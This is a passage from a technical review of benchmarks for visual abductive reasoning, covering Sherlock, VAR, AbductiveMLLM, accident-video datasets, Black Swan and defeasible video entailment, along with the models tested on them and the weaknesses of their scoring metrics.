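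$$b_k = \sum_{i,j} h_i\, W_{ijk}\, o_j$$

The weights $W_{ijk}$ are learned. Because each term is a product, a raised arm can count towards "opening a cupboard" when the object is a cupboard but not when it is a sofa. Another model lets each pair draw on similar pairs in the same picture. The full system, BiGED, combines both ideas, pools the results into a single summary of the picture, and scores each of the 157 actions.

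The main measure is recall at ten, the share of the true actions that appear among a model's ten highest-scoring predictions. For the human baseline, people looked at 100 test images and picked the likely past actions from the whole list.

| System | Recall at ten |
|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| BiGED, objects labelled by hand | 60.6% |
| Counting rule, objects labelled by hand | 48.9% |
| BiGED, objects labelled by a detector | 43.6% |
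| CLIP with a trained classifier on top | 40.2% |
| VILA, a vision-language model, after fine-tuning | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5, given a written list of objects and relations | 25.2% |
| CLIP without further training | 21.9% |
| An image network trained directly on the pictures | 16.8% |

BiGED's recall of 60.6 per cent depends on a person having correctly labelled the objects in each picture. With labels from a detector, which a real robot would need, recall fell to 43.6 per cent. With hand labels, adding the next few frames raised recall by less than a point.

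The counting rule is the most informative comparison. It finds the training pictures with exactly the same objects as the given picture and counts how often each action had occurred in them. This is induction by Douven's criterion, like the inference about Louise, yet the rule found almost half of the past actions.

The counting rule fails when a combination of objects is new, because it then gives every action the same probability. One picture showed a person with a blanket, a bag and a vacuum cleaner. The counting rule's ten guesses were about brooms, lights and cups, and none was right. BiGED's ten guesses included five of the seven true actions, among them sitting on the floor. Tan and colleagues picked this example by hand, but it shows that a learned model can infer actions from a new combination of objects.

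Even BiGED relied heavily on the names of the objects. Tan and colleagues compared versions by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model ranks true actions above false ones. BiGED scored 24.6 from visual features alone, 30.3 from names alone and 35.8 from both. When the detector's names replaced the correct ones, it scored 24.1, slightly worse than with no names. The simpler model that only multiplies person and object numbers scored 35.6 with both kinds of input, so BiGED's added complexity improved the score very little.

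People did better when they judged one action at a time, reaching 92.3 per cent on the yes-or-no task, while BiGED fell slightly to 57.4. People and models both did poorly at putting the actions in order, with people getting 14.0 per cent of the positions right and the best model 10.5. These low scores come mainly from a lack of evidence, since a picture of someone at a table with a cup and a laptop gives little indication of which they picked up first.

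### Newer models

A search found no published scores on Sherlock or the past-actions task for vision-language models from 2025 or 2026. The newest model Tan and colleagues tested was VILA, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning in current models, cites Sherlock only as related work. The figures above therefore probably understate what current systems could do.

The form of the Sherlock tests may be one obstacle to testing current models. The Allen Institute for AI's *Sherlock* page offers the training and validation data but keeps the test answers private, and scores submissions through a leaderboard. Retrieval also requires scoring every region against every candidate sentence, about 23 million pairs. CLIP can process each region and each sentence once and then compare the resulting lists of numbers, which takes little compute, but a model that processes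 an image and a sentence together would have to run separately on each pair. The comparison task would need fewer than 5,000 runs on the test images, so current models could easily be tested on it.

*NL-EYE* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) is a test for vision-language models, motivated by the question of whether a system that detected a wet floor would warn someone about slipping. The model is given one image as the premise and others as hypotheses, and must say which hypothesis is more plausible and why. Because the hypotheses are images, the model cannot rely on familiar wording, but it still only chooses among explanations that someone else has prepared.

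*Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes* uses ordinary video frames, in which many actions leave no visible trace. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) also records the heat that people leave on things they touch, so a warm patch on a chair is evidence that somebody sat there recently. GPT-5, one of the vision-language models tested, was asked what had happened 30 seconds earlier. It named the right action 88.4 per cent of the time and had it among its top three answers 94.6 per cent of the time. The two papers use different data and scoring, so their results are not comparable.

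## Inferring an event missing from a video

A researcher can cut one event out of a video, ask a system what happened in the gap, and compare its answer with the missing footage. The system sees what came before and after the gap, as in the ART stories, rather than a single frame.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Abductive Reasoning*, turned this idea into a test called VAR, after the paper's title.

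### Hiding one event

Each VAR example is a video divided into events, with one event blacked out. The system has to write a sentence about every event, including the hidden one. In one video, a woman walks along a diving board, and after the gap she stands on a podium and waves. The reference sentence for the hidden event describes her flipping and diving into the water with a small splash.

VAR has 8,606 examples from 3,718 videos. The videos average 4.2 events each, with about 38 seconds per event. One video can supply several examples, each with a different event hidden. Models train on 7,053 examples and are tested on 1,093, and no video appears in both sets.

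The team started with about 37,000 YouTube videos, television scenes and film clips that earlier projects had already mostly divided into events. They dropped videos with a single event, and three people then judged whether the events in each remaining video were related as cause and effect. About a tenth of the videos remained. Annotators next marked which events could be the hidden one. An event qualified if it explained some of the others well, or if someone who knew only the other events could imagine that it had happened.

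The second condition allows hidden events that don't explain the others. In the paper's example, a man falls off a running horse, lies hurt on the ground, and is taken to hospital. Annotators could hide either of the last two events. The injury explains the trip to hospital, so inferring it is abduction. Inferring the trip to hospital is predicting what happens next, since it explains neither the fall nor the injury. Liang and colleagues knowingly call both "abductive" and combine them in their scores, so VAR partly measures prediction.

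Annotators then wrote new descriptions of all the events, leaving out details that did not matter to the story, such as the colour of a boy's jacket. Three other people watched the visible events, read the sentence about the hidden one, and voted on whether it was a sound explanation. The team rewrote or dropped any example without a majority.

It is less clear whether the reference sentences are guesses or descriptions of the hidden event. According to the paper's supplement, the annotators who wrote them could not see that event, which would make each reference a guess. But a detail like the "small splash" is hard to guess, so some annotators may have drawn on older captions of the same videos. *Finding the Trigger* (2025) objects that explanations written this way are subjective, because they depend on who wrote them.

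### REASONER

Liang and colleagues also built a neural network for the task, called REASONER. Its encoder relates the events to one another, and a series of decoders generates the sentences.

The encoder starts with a list of numbers for each visible event, calculated from 50 of its frames. The hidden event starts as a list of zeros. The encoder fills in that list using attention, the same step that RCA used to relate the patches of an image. Attention by itself ignores order, which matters here because causes come before effects. REASONER therefore adds a term for order to the usual score of how relevant event $m$ is to event $n$:

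$$A_{nm} = X_n W^q (X_m W^k)^{T} + X_n R_{\,n-m+N}^{T}$$

$X_n$ is the list of numbers for event $n$, and $N$ is the number of events. The matrices $W^q$, $W^k$ and $R$ are learned, and $R$ has a separate row for each distance and direction between two events. With three events, the network uses row 4 to relate the second event to the one before it, and row 2 to relate the first event to the one after it. Because $X_n$ multiplies the row, the effect of distance also depends on what is happening in event $n$. For example, the cause of people's laughter probably came just before it, while a fall from a horse can matter for years afterwards. The encoder also keeps the blank event from influencing the visible ones.

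The sentences then take shape in rounds:

1. The first decoder writes a sentence for each event separately. The average probability that it gave to the words it chose becomes the sentence's confidence.
2. A second decoder rewrites every sentence, this time with a summary of all the sentences from the first round.
3. The network repeats the rewriting until it has done it three times, updating the confidences each time.

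The confidences affect how much each sentence draws on the others. The network sorts them into ten levels and adds a learned number to the attention score between two sentences. This number depends on the difference between their levels. The network can therefore learn to use confident sentences about the visible events to improve a doubtful sentence about the hidden one. But high confidence only means that the words were probable, and a stock phrase such as "a man is talking to the camera" may be probable and still be wrong.

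Training minimises this quantity:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + 0.2\,\big\lVert f(\tilde V_h) - f(\hat V_h)\big\rVert_2$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is low when the decoders in every round give a high probability to the reference sentences. In the second term, $\tilde V_h$ is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for the hidden event when that event is blacked out, and $\hat V_h$ is the list that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the complete video. The function $f$ is a small learned network. Minimising the distance between the two lists brings the prediction closer to the real event, which is available to the network only during training.

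### Scoring a sentence against a reference

Researchers score VAR answers with automatic measures that compare them with the reference sentences. BLEU, which was designed for machine translation, counts runs of words that occur in both texts. BLEU@4 uses runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU@4} = \min\!\left(1, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The number $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the system's text that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the system's text and the reference. The first factor lowers the score of answers that are too short.

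For example, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AbductiveMLLM*, print several systems' answers for a video of a man playing with his dog. The reference for the hidden event is "The man throws it again and the dog returns it". Two of the answers compare with it as follows, with BLEU given out of 100:

| Shared with the reference | "The man throws the frisbee again and the dog catches it" | "The dog runs after the frisbee and brings it back to the trainer" |
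|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 11 | 5 of 13 |
| Two-word runs | 5 of 10 | 1 of 12 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| BLEU@4 | 35 | 0 |

The second answer leaves out the throw, but "brings it back" means the same as "returns it", unlike "catches it". A score of zero seems much too harsh. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts for the whole test set before combining them, so a single zero barely affects the total score, but every paraphrase still loses points in the same way.

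CIDEr, a measure for image captions, also counts shared runs of up to four words but gives rare ones more weight. The weight of a run is the number of times it occurs in the sentence multiplied by the logarithm of $D/d$, where $D$ is the number of test items and $d$ is the number whose references contain the run. If $g_n(c)$ and $g_n(r)$ are the lists of weights for the $n$-word runs in the answer and the reference, then

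$$\text{CIDEr} = \frac{10}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(r)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(r)\rVert}$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so an exact copy of the reference scores 1,000. The measure gives little weight to "the dog" and a lot to "podium", so it rewards systems that name the right objects.

BERTScore is meant to recognise paraphrases. A pretrained language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it. The measure matches every word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa, then averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages. "Brings it back" would get some credit for "returns it". Liang and colleagues use a version rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about zero. But BERTScore compares an answer with a single reference, so a different explanation gets credit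 only as far as it resembles that reference.

### Where REASONER fell short

For the human baseline, ten volunteers took the same test on 500 of the examples, without seeing the hidden events. Liang and colleagues compared them with REASONER and with five networks designed to describe videos, two of which are shown here:

| CIDEr | Visible events | Hidden event |
|---|---|---|
| People | 155.7 | 147.8 |
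| REASONER | 38.3 | 30.8 |
| PDVC, the best of the five | 33.6 | 25.1 |
| VTrans | 31.1 | 7.1 |

REASONER is almost as far behind people on the visible events, which require no abduction, as on the hidden event, where Liang and colleagues emphasise the gap. Hiding an event lowered people's scores by 5 per cent and REASONER's by 20 per cent, so inferring the hidden event was harder for the network. But its main problem was describing what it had been shown, since it scored only 39.5 even when no event was hidden.

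Each part of REASONER helped a little. Averaged over all events, a basic network scored 30.0 on CIDEr. Adding the order-aware attention raised this to 32.3, adding the repeated rewriting alone raised it to 33.7, and adding both raised it to 36.1. The full network scored 35.2 without the confidences and 35.5 without the loss that pulls the guess towards the real event. That loss was designed to help with the hidden event, but most events are visible, so these averages are a poor measure of how much it does.

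When the team replaced the video with the reference sentences for the visible events, REASONER's CIDEr score on the hidden event fell from 30.8 to 15.8. The video evidently provided information that the sentences did not. But a network trained on about 12,600 short descriptions has little general knowledge to help it interpret a written story, so a large language model might do much better with the same sentences.

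### Proposing explanations without seeing the video

AbductiveMLLM, which Chang and colleagues published in January 2026, uses such a language model to generate hypotheses and the video to select among them. Chang and colleagues call the part that does this REASONER, but it is a different system from the 2022 network, so "the verbal module" is a clearer name. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for each visible event.
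2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gets the captions but not the video, and proposes what happened in the gap. The team asks it many times, with a setting that makes its answers more varied.
3. A filter compares the proposals with the video and keeps the best three.
4. Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, gets the three proposals and the video, with random pixels in place of the hidden event. It then writes the final explanation.

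The filter turns the video and the proposals into lists of numbers. When the gap is in the middle, the score of a proposal $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \cos\big(X_{\text{before}} + X_y,\; X_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The situation before the gap plus what happened in the gap should add up to the situation after it. Suppose the list for the earlier events is (1, 0) and the list for the later ones is (1, 1). Adding a proposal with the list (0, 1) to the earlier list gives (1, 1), which scores 1. Adding one with the list (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which scores 0.71.

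The filter learns these lists through contrastive training, as CLIP did on Sherlock. For every reference sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 false ones, with instructions to change the meaning but stay consistent with the captions. This consistency makes the training hard, but it also makes many of the "false" sentences reasonable explanations of the visible events, so the filter learns to reject good alternatives to the reference. The filter might also learn to tell human-written sentences from GPT-4o-mini's, which would be useless later, when GPT-4o-mini has written all the proposals.

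The other half of AbductiveMLLM works with pictures. Chang and colleagues compare it to a person imagining a water truck spraying the street. It is based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and the team added small trainable parts so that it could handle video. The generator learns to reconstruct the missing event with the help of frames from the visible events and of the numbers from which Qwen2-VL produces its answer. After training the two halves separately, the team trains them together on

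$$L = L_{\text{words}} + 5\,L_{\text{image}}$$

where $L_{\text{image}}$ is the generator's error in removing the noise. The generator can only do well if Qwen2-VL's numbers contain information about what the missing event looked like, so training pushes Qwen2-VL to include it. REASONER's extra loss served a similar purpose. The generator has no direct part in writing the explanation, so it does not matter whether its pictures are any good.

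### Most of the gain came from fine-tuning

These are scores on VAR's hidden events. UPD-Trans is a 2024 network built for this task. Of the systems in the last three rows, VTrans had no information about the other events, and the other two had no training on VAR.

| System | BLEU@4 | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.4 | 147.8 | 40.6 |
| AbductiveMLLM | 6.5 | 57.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on VAR | 5.7 | 50.8 | 36.0 |
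| UPD-Trans | 5.4 | 41.7 | 30.8 |
| REASONER (2022) | 3.4 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 2.4 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| VTrans | 0.7 | 7.1 | 22.1 |

AbductiveMLLM scored 27.8 CIDEr points higher than the untuned Qwen2-VL-7B on which it is based. Ordinary fine-tuning on VAR's examples accounts for 21.6 of these points (78 per cent), and the verbal and image modules add the other 6.2. On YouCookII, a set of cooking videos that the team adapted by hiding one step at a time, fine-tuning accounts for 32.6 points of a 41.9-point gain, also 78 per cent.

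The 6.2 points are themselves uncertain. The image generator alone raised the fine-tuned model from 50.8 to 55.0, and the proposals alone raised it to 53.6. But with the generator in place, the benefit of the proposals depended on how many Qwen2-VL received:

| Proposals given to Qwen2-VL | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 55.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |

Using three proposals scored two points higher than using none, and every other number scored slightly lower than none. Chang and colleagues made this comparison on the test examples and then used three throughout, so part of the advantage may be luck. They also give only one score for each setting. Telling whether generating and filtering proposals helps at all would require repeated training runs and choosing the settings on separate data.

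Fine-tuning may improve a model's guesses, but it also teaches the model to write like VAR's annotators, in short, plain sentences about who did what. The scores reward this style heavily, as the last two rows of the table show. VTrans processes each event separately, so it has no evidence from which to infer the hidden one. It wrote that a man "begins playing the instrument" when the hidden event was a dive, people taunting a bull, or stain drying on a fence. GPT-4o-mini had the visible events, and its answer for the frisbee video was a wordy but sensible remark about a dog and its owner training or playing. Any reasonable reader would rank GPT-4o-mini higher, yet it scored no better than VTrans on CIDEr and far worse on BERTScore.

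We therefore cannot tell how much of the 21.6 points reflects better inference. One could fine-tune a model only on descriptions of visible events and then test it on hidden ones. The model would learn the style without practice at filling gaps, so the remaining difference would be a fairer measure of learning to explain.

### Good explanations that the reference does not mention

A single reference leaves out other good explanations, which is a more serious objection than style and also applied to AbductionBench's judge. If a boy throws a frisbee and later has it in his hand, the dog may have brought it back, or a passer-by may have. Whichever explanation the reference omits loses points on every measure.

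Penalties for good alternative answers cannot explain the whole gap between people and machines, because they affect people too. In Liang and colleagues' human baseline, the volunteers also had to guess, and the measures also compared their guesses with one reference, yet they scored 147.8 on CIDEr. People do have an advantage unrelated to abduction, since they tend to describe scenes with the same words as other people. But the volunteers' BLEU score was only 11.4, which shows how loosely even good answers match the references.

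Liang and colleagues also asked three volunteers to compare pairs of answers to 500 examples. For the hidden event, the volunteers chose REASONER's sentence over PDVC's in 29.9 per cent of comparisons, and many of the others were ties. Overall, they preferred REASONER's answers to PDVC's, and people's answers to REASONER's, the same order as the automatic measures gave.

However, the gap between REASONER and people was smaller in the volunteers' judgements than in CIDEr. For the visible events, the volunteers preferred the human sentence in 39.5 per cent of comparisons and REASONER's in 16.0 per cent, and found the two equally good in 35.3 per cent. REASONER therefore did at least as well as a person about half the time, although its CIDEr on the task was a quarter of the human score. The study supports using the measures to rank systems trained on the same sentences, but it did not include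 any system that writes in a different style. It also doesn't support reading a CIDEr of 57.0 against 147.8 as "39 per cent of human ability". By BERTScore, AbductiveMLLM is less than four points behind people.

In the more recent *From Cause to Effect*, Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev (2026) look for better measures. They ask models to write the chain of events connecting a given start to a given end, such as how taking a selfie led to a hiking stick hitting a groundhog. The model can watch the whole video, so it does not have to infer anything hidden, but the scoring problem is the same. To test the measures, they damaged good answers by swapping events, shuffling them or replacing some with unrelated ones, which should lower the score a sound measure gives. Measures that compare the meanings of sentences detected the damage much more reliably than measures that count shared words.

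Their other measure, Causal-QA, uses multiple-choice questions about what happened in the middle instead of comparing sentences. A small language model answers them using only the generated chain, so a chain can score well in any wording if it contains the right facts. The team kept questions that this model could answer from the reference chain but not from the start and end alone. People who read the reference chains answered 94.2 per cent of a sample correctly. On VAR, however, Causal-QA would still mark the passer-by as wrong, because the questions would come from what actually happened.

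*TempCloze* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses video clips instead of written answers. A model sees the beginning and end of a video and picks the missing middle from four clips. In one version of the test, the wrong clips show other moments from the same video, so the model has to infer what happened in the gap. Seed1.8, a ByteDance model, chose correctly 96.3 per cent of the time, and people 96 per cent. In a second version, the wrong clips show the right moment but start or end at the wrong point, and in a third they play it backwards or out of order. Seed1.8 got all three versions right for 70.8 per cent of the videos, compared with 92 per cent for people.

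These scores vary widely between models. On the question of what happened, GPT-5.4 scored 68.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.5, and both have since been succeeded by stronger models. Unlike VAR, TempCloze has an objectively correct answer to every question, but it tests only whether a model can choose the right clip. A model may also do this by noticing that the movement continues smoothly from the beginning, without understanding why the events happened.

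### Why did the cars crash?

Traffic accidents suit this kind of test because people want to know their causes and cameras record many of them. But the dataset has to be built carefully, or a model may be able to answer without using the video.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, collected 11,727 accident videos filmed from cars, in a dataset called MM-AU. For each video, a model must choose the reason for the accident from five possible answers. The best model trained on the dataset chose correctly 89.0 per cent of the time. Fang and colleagues also built a system that they call abductive, but they tested it by having it generate accident videos from written reasons, which is the reverse of abduction because it goes from a stated cause to its effect. When the reason was included, the car or pedestrian involved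 appeared earlier in the generated video.

The 89 per cent looks less impressive after a blind control. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested four vision-language models on MM-AU with and without the video. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights and had not been trained on MM-AU. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and the models averaged 53.3 per cent without the video and 48.6 per cent with it. One model got worse as it received more frames, from 8 up to 256. The same correct answers recur in the dataset, one of them 234 times, so a model can do well by choosing whatever usually causes accidents, which in Bayesian terms means relying on the prior and ignoring the evidence.

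Korkut and colleagues then tried to keep only the questions that the video helps to answer, leaving 836 of 2,453. LLaVA-OneVision, a model they had not used to choose the questions, scored 30.4 per cent on these without the video and 37.8 per cent with it.

*SUTD-TrafficQA* (Xu, Huang and Liu, 2021) is a sounder dataset, with 62,535 human-written questions of six kinds about 10,080 traffic videos. Two kinds call for abduction. "Attribution" questions ask for the causes of an event, such as a rear-end collision, and "reverse reasoning" questions ask what happened before the clip begins. In one video, a white sedan that has missed its exit changes lanes illegally, a blue truck has to brake suddenly, and an accident follows. Xu and colleagues limited how often the same answer is correct, and they tested networks given only the text. With four options per question, these networks scored between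 25.2 and 26.7 per cent, close to guessing. The best network given video scored 37.1 per cent, and three volunteers averaged 95.4 per cent.

The four models in the 2026 audit averaged 30.9 per cent on SUTD-TrafficQA without the video and 42.7 per cent with it, so the video does help here. *Traffic-MLLM* (2025) reports 50.8 per cent for a model trained on traffic scenes, against 46.0 for Qwen3-VL, a general model. These are small models, and their scores average over all six kinds of question, some of which only require identifying the type of vehicle in the picture. A score for attribution and reverse reasoning alone would be a better measure of abduction.

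*CrashSight* (2026) contains 250 videos of crashes filmed by roadside cameras and about 13,000 multiple-choice questions. The eight vision-language models tested on it described the scenes well but had trouble with questions about causes and the order of events.

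## Revising an explanation when new evidence arrives

A model can often name the right cause without weighing any evidence, because that cause is common. This strategy fails when evidence arrives in parts and the best explanation changes along the way, since a model that always gives the usual cause will be wrong at least once. Changing the answer every time also fails, because new evidence often doesn't overturn a good hypothesis. A fair test of revision therefore needs some hypotheses that later evidence overturns and some that it doesn't.

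### Guessing first and seeing the rest later

*Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from 1,655 short videos in which something goes wrong. Half of these videos last less than nine seconds. They come from Oops!, a collection of YouTube clips that records when the unexpected event happens in each one.

The team cut each video into three parts. If the surprise comes at time $t$, the first part ends at $0.8t$ so that it doesn't reveal the surprise. The last part is the final fifth of the video, and the middle part contains the event. In a ten-second video with the surprise at five seconds, the parts last four, four and two seconds.

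One annotator worked through each video in three steps:

1. They saw only the first part and wrote three guesses about what would happen next.
2. They saw the last part as well, marked each guess as still possible or not, and replaced the ones they rejected.
3. They saw the whole video, judged their remaining explanations again, and described what really happened.

Three tasks for models follow these steps. In the table, "judges" means the model answers yes or no when asked whether a given hypothesis holds.

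| Task | What the model sees | Writes an answer | Chooses among three | Judges one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | First part | 1,655 questions | None | None |
| Detective | First and last parts | 1,655 | 2,415 | 4,917 |
| Reporter | Whole video | 1,655 | 1,410 | 1,762 |

Detective is the abductive task, since the model must explain how the beginning led to the end. In Forecaster, the model makes a prediction. In Reporter, the model sees everything, and the difficulty is to reject a hypothesis that fits the beginning and end but not the middle.

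Most of the wrong options are guesses that the annotator made in step 1 and withdrew in step 2. They fit the beginning of the video but conflict with its end, so a model that ignores the new evidence is likely to choose them. In one video, a man takes a box of wine bottles from a shelf in a storeroom, and at the end the shelf is leaning and its contents are on the floor. In one wrong option, he throws the box in frustration. In the right one, the other boxes fall as he removes his. For 1,048 of the 3,825 multiple-choice questions, the annotator had not withdrawn enough guesses, so LLaVA-Video, a vision-language model, described the first part of the video, and GPT-4o rewrote the description to match the other options. Those 1,048 questions test revision less directly.

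In Detective, an explanation that the annotator accepted in step 2 counts as correct even if the full video later refuted it. This rule is sensible because the best explanation of what one has seen can still be false, but it complicates one of the paper's findings. GPT-4o chose the credited option 57.0 per cent of the time on a "hard" subset of questions, where the full video had refuted every explanation the annotator accepted, and 67.1 per cent of the time on the rest. Chinchure and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with highly unpredictable events. But the credited options in this subset are mistaken guesses, so they may have been less clearly better than the other options, which could also explain the lower score.

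### How the models of 2024 did

The team tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and four models with public weights in October and November 2024. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice questions, and 50 per cent of the time on the others if true and false hypotheses are equally common.

| | Detective, choosing | Detective, judging | Reporter, choosing | Reporter, judging |
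|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9% | 59.3% | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| VILA-1.5 | 51.8% | 57.6% | 54.3% | 50.6% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 53.5% | 57.7% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| VideoChat2 | 29.9% | 63.0% | 51.6% | 44.3% |

The human baseline is high. Two students from the laboratory answered a sample of the questions, and the paper reports the higher score.

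In the two columns for judging, people were more accurate with the whole video than with only its ends, while all six models were less accurate. Part of the reason is that the Reporter hypotheses are harder to refute. The annotator wrote or kept them after seeing how the video ended, so the false ones are often wrong only in a detail of the middle. In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly towards a woman. The false hypothesis says that something "hits the other person", and the models accepted it even though they had the full video. The harder hypotheses can't fully explain the models' drop, because people judged them too and became more accurate.

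Judging one hypothesis is harder than choosing among three because ranking the options is not enough, as in AbductionBench's questions with several right answers. Differences in wording between the three options may also help a model choose.

Black Swan does not test whether models can give up their own answers, which is one difficulty of revision. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, and the hypotheses came from the annotators. In a different task, where language models had to name a hacker group from evidence that arrived over several turns, they rarely gave up an earlier answer.

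### Seeing, comparing and reasoning

To find out where the models go wrong, Chinchure and colleagues tested LLaVA-Video on 150 Detective questions with and without written help from people. Its accuracy was 58.6 per cent without help, 65.0 per cent with descriptions of the first and last parts of the video, and 68.6 per cent with a comparison of the two parts as well. On the storeroom video, the model kept choosing the man's frustration as the explanation until it received the comparison, which mentioned that the shelf had tipped.

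The team concludes that models need better perception and comprehension, but most of the gap to the human score has other causes, since about two thirds of it remained after people had done the watching and comparing. Some of the remaining gap may come from detail that the descriptions left out, and some probably comes from weak reasoning in a small model.

Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning raised its score on a sample of Detective questions from 71.8 to 77.1 per cent, but lowered its score on Reporter from 75.4 to 71.8. These effects are small, and LLaVA-Video's scores also changed, by 2.4 and 1.5 points, although it wrote out reasons in only 14 of 300 answers. In some of its mistakes, GPT-4o relied on how things usually behave. For example, it reasoned that a garbage truck picks up garbage, when the truck in the video had malfunctioned.

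A later study, *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), found a similar split. Four models had to pick the correct one of two statements about a video, where the wrong one denied that an event had happened. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points when the researchers supplied the events, but it could not make up for evidence the models had missed, and it lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points when they had to find the event in natural video.

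When models wrote their own explanations, whether they did better than people depended on the task. Human raters scored the correctness of answers for 20 videos from 1 to 5. On Forecaster, GPT-4o got 3.72 and people got 3.38, so the model's predictions were at least as good. On Detective, people got 4.11 and the best model got 3.60. A language model that compared the same Detective answers with references ranked VILA-1.5 above people, which again shows that comparing answers with references works poorly when several explanations are good.

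### Tracking beliefs from frame to frame

An overlapping team tried to build revision into the model's processing of a video. In the system of Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, a vision-language model writes several hypotheses about what will happen next, based on a summary of the video so far and the latest frames. It gives each hypothesis $b_i$ a probability before seeing the next frame and another one afterwards. The system then measures surprise as the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

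$$S = \sum_i P_{\text{post}}(b_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{post}}(b_i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(b_i)}$$

Suppose a woman is riding a Segway, and the hypotheses are that she rides on (probability 0.7), turns (0.2) or loses her balance (0.1). If a new frame changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the surprise is 0.6 × log 7, or about 1.17. If the frame leaves them unchanged, the surprise is 0.

These hypotheses are predictions rather than explanations, but revising an explanation requires the same updating step. That step also has the "bad lot" problem. The probabilities always add up to one, so they depend only on how the hypotheses compare with one another. If the only two hypotheses are that she rides on and that she turns, and her fall makes both equally implausible, each keeps its probability of 0.5 and the system gives no sign that the fall was unexpected.

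The method's best version placed the surprising moment of an Oops! video within a quarter of a second 62.9 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (62.1 per cent). Within one second, the figures were 69.1 per cent for the method and 88.0 per cent for people. Volunteers also rated the hypotheses for 100 videos before and after seeing the new frame, and the shifts in their ratings correlated strongly with the method's (0.87).

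The system uses surprise to decide which frames to examine closely, since vision-language models can process only a limited number. On Black Swan's Reporter multiple-choice questions, this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL from 67.2 to 69.5 per cent for the small version and from 69.4 to 71.7 per cent for a larger one. Both improved scores are below GPT-4o's score from a year earlier.

Scores for the strongest models of 2026 are missing. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited submissions between February and 15 April, but its page lists no results. The page still cites a gap of up to 32 points between models and people, but that figure comes from judging hypotheses in 2024. The challenge uses only multiple-choice questions, where the largest gap was 25 points.

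### Does an update strengthen or weaken a hypothesis?

New evidence can also come as a sentence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters—or Double-Down*, call their version of the task defeasible video entailment. A model gets a video $V$, a hypothesis $H$ about it and a written update $U$, and must decide whether the update strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. In terms of probability, it strengthens the hypothesis if

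$$P(H \mid V, U) > P(H \mid V)$$

By Bayes's rule, an update strengthens a hypothesis when the update is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the paper's example, Rachel seems frustrated because Gavin stares at women. Learning that he was on the phone with his mother discussing women's body shapes strengthens this explanation. Learning that he was pretending Rachel was his secretary weakens it, because that would also frustrate her.

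The 986 test items come from television and film clips paired with statements that earlier annotators had labelled true or false. Zhang and colleagues removed the passage that showed whether each statement was true, and annotators then described the missing passage in a sentence, which became the update. The update is a strengthener if the statement is true and a weakener if it is false, with 493 of each.

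This construction guarantees that updates are relevant, but it may also make the video unnecessary. An update that describes the deciding part of the video will often support or contradict the hypothesis so plainly that a reader could classify it from the two sentences alone. A blind control, which withholds the video, would measure how often this happens.

The team's method for improving the models has three steps:

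1. The vision-language model writes two arguments, one for why the update strengthens the hypothesis and one for why it weakens it.
2. The model describes the video, a speech recogniser transcribes the dialogue, and a language model merges the two into one description.
3. A language model that cannot see the video corrects both arguments and picks the better one.

The table shows the effect on four of the six systems tested. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and an unbiased model would answer "strengthens" about half the time.

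| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the method | Answered "strengthens" alone | Answered "strengthens" with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 61.1% | 77.8% | 21.6% | 40.0% |
| VideoGPT+ | 72.8% | 77.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% |
| VideoLLaMA2, video only | 59.8% | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2, video and sound | 52.9% | 78.8% | 95.2% | 42.9% |

On its own, the last model labeled almost every update a strengthener, so it was barely responding to the evidence. Making it argue both sides removed that bias. Removing this step lowered the four models' scores by 4 to 8 points, whereas removing the improved description lowered them by at most 3.

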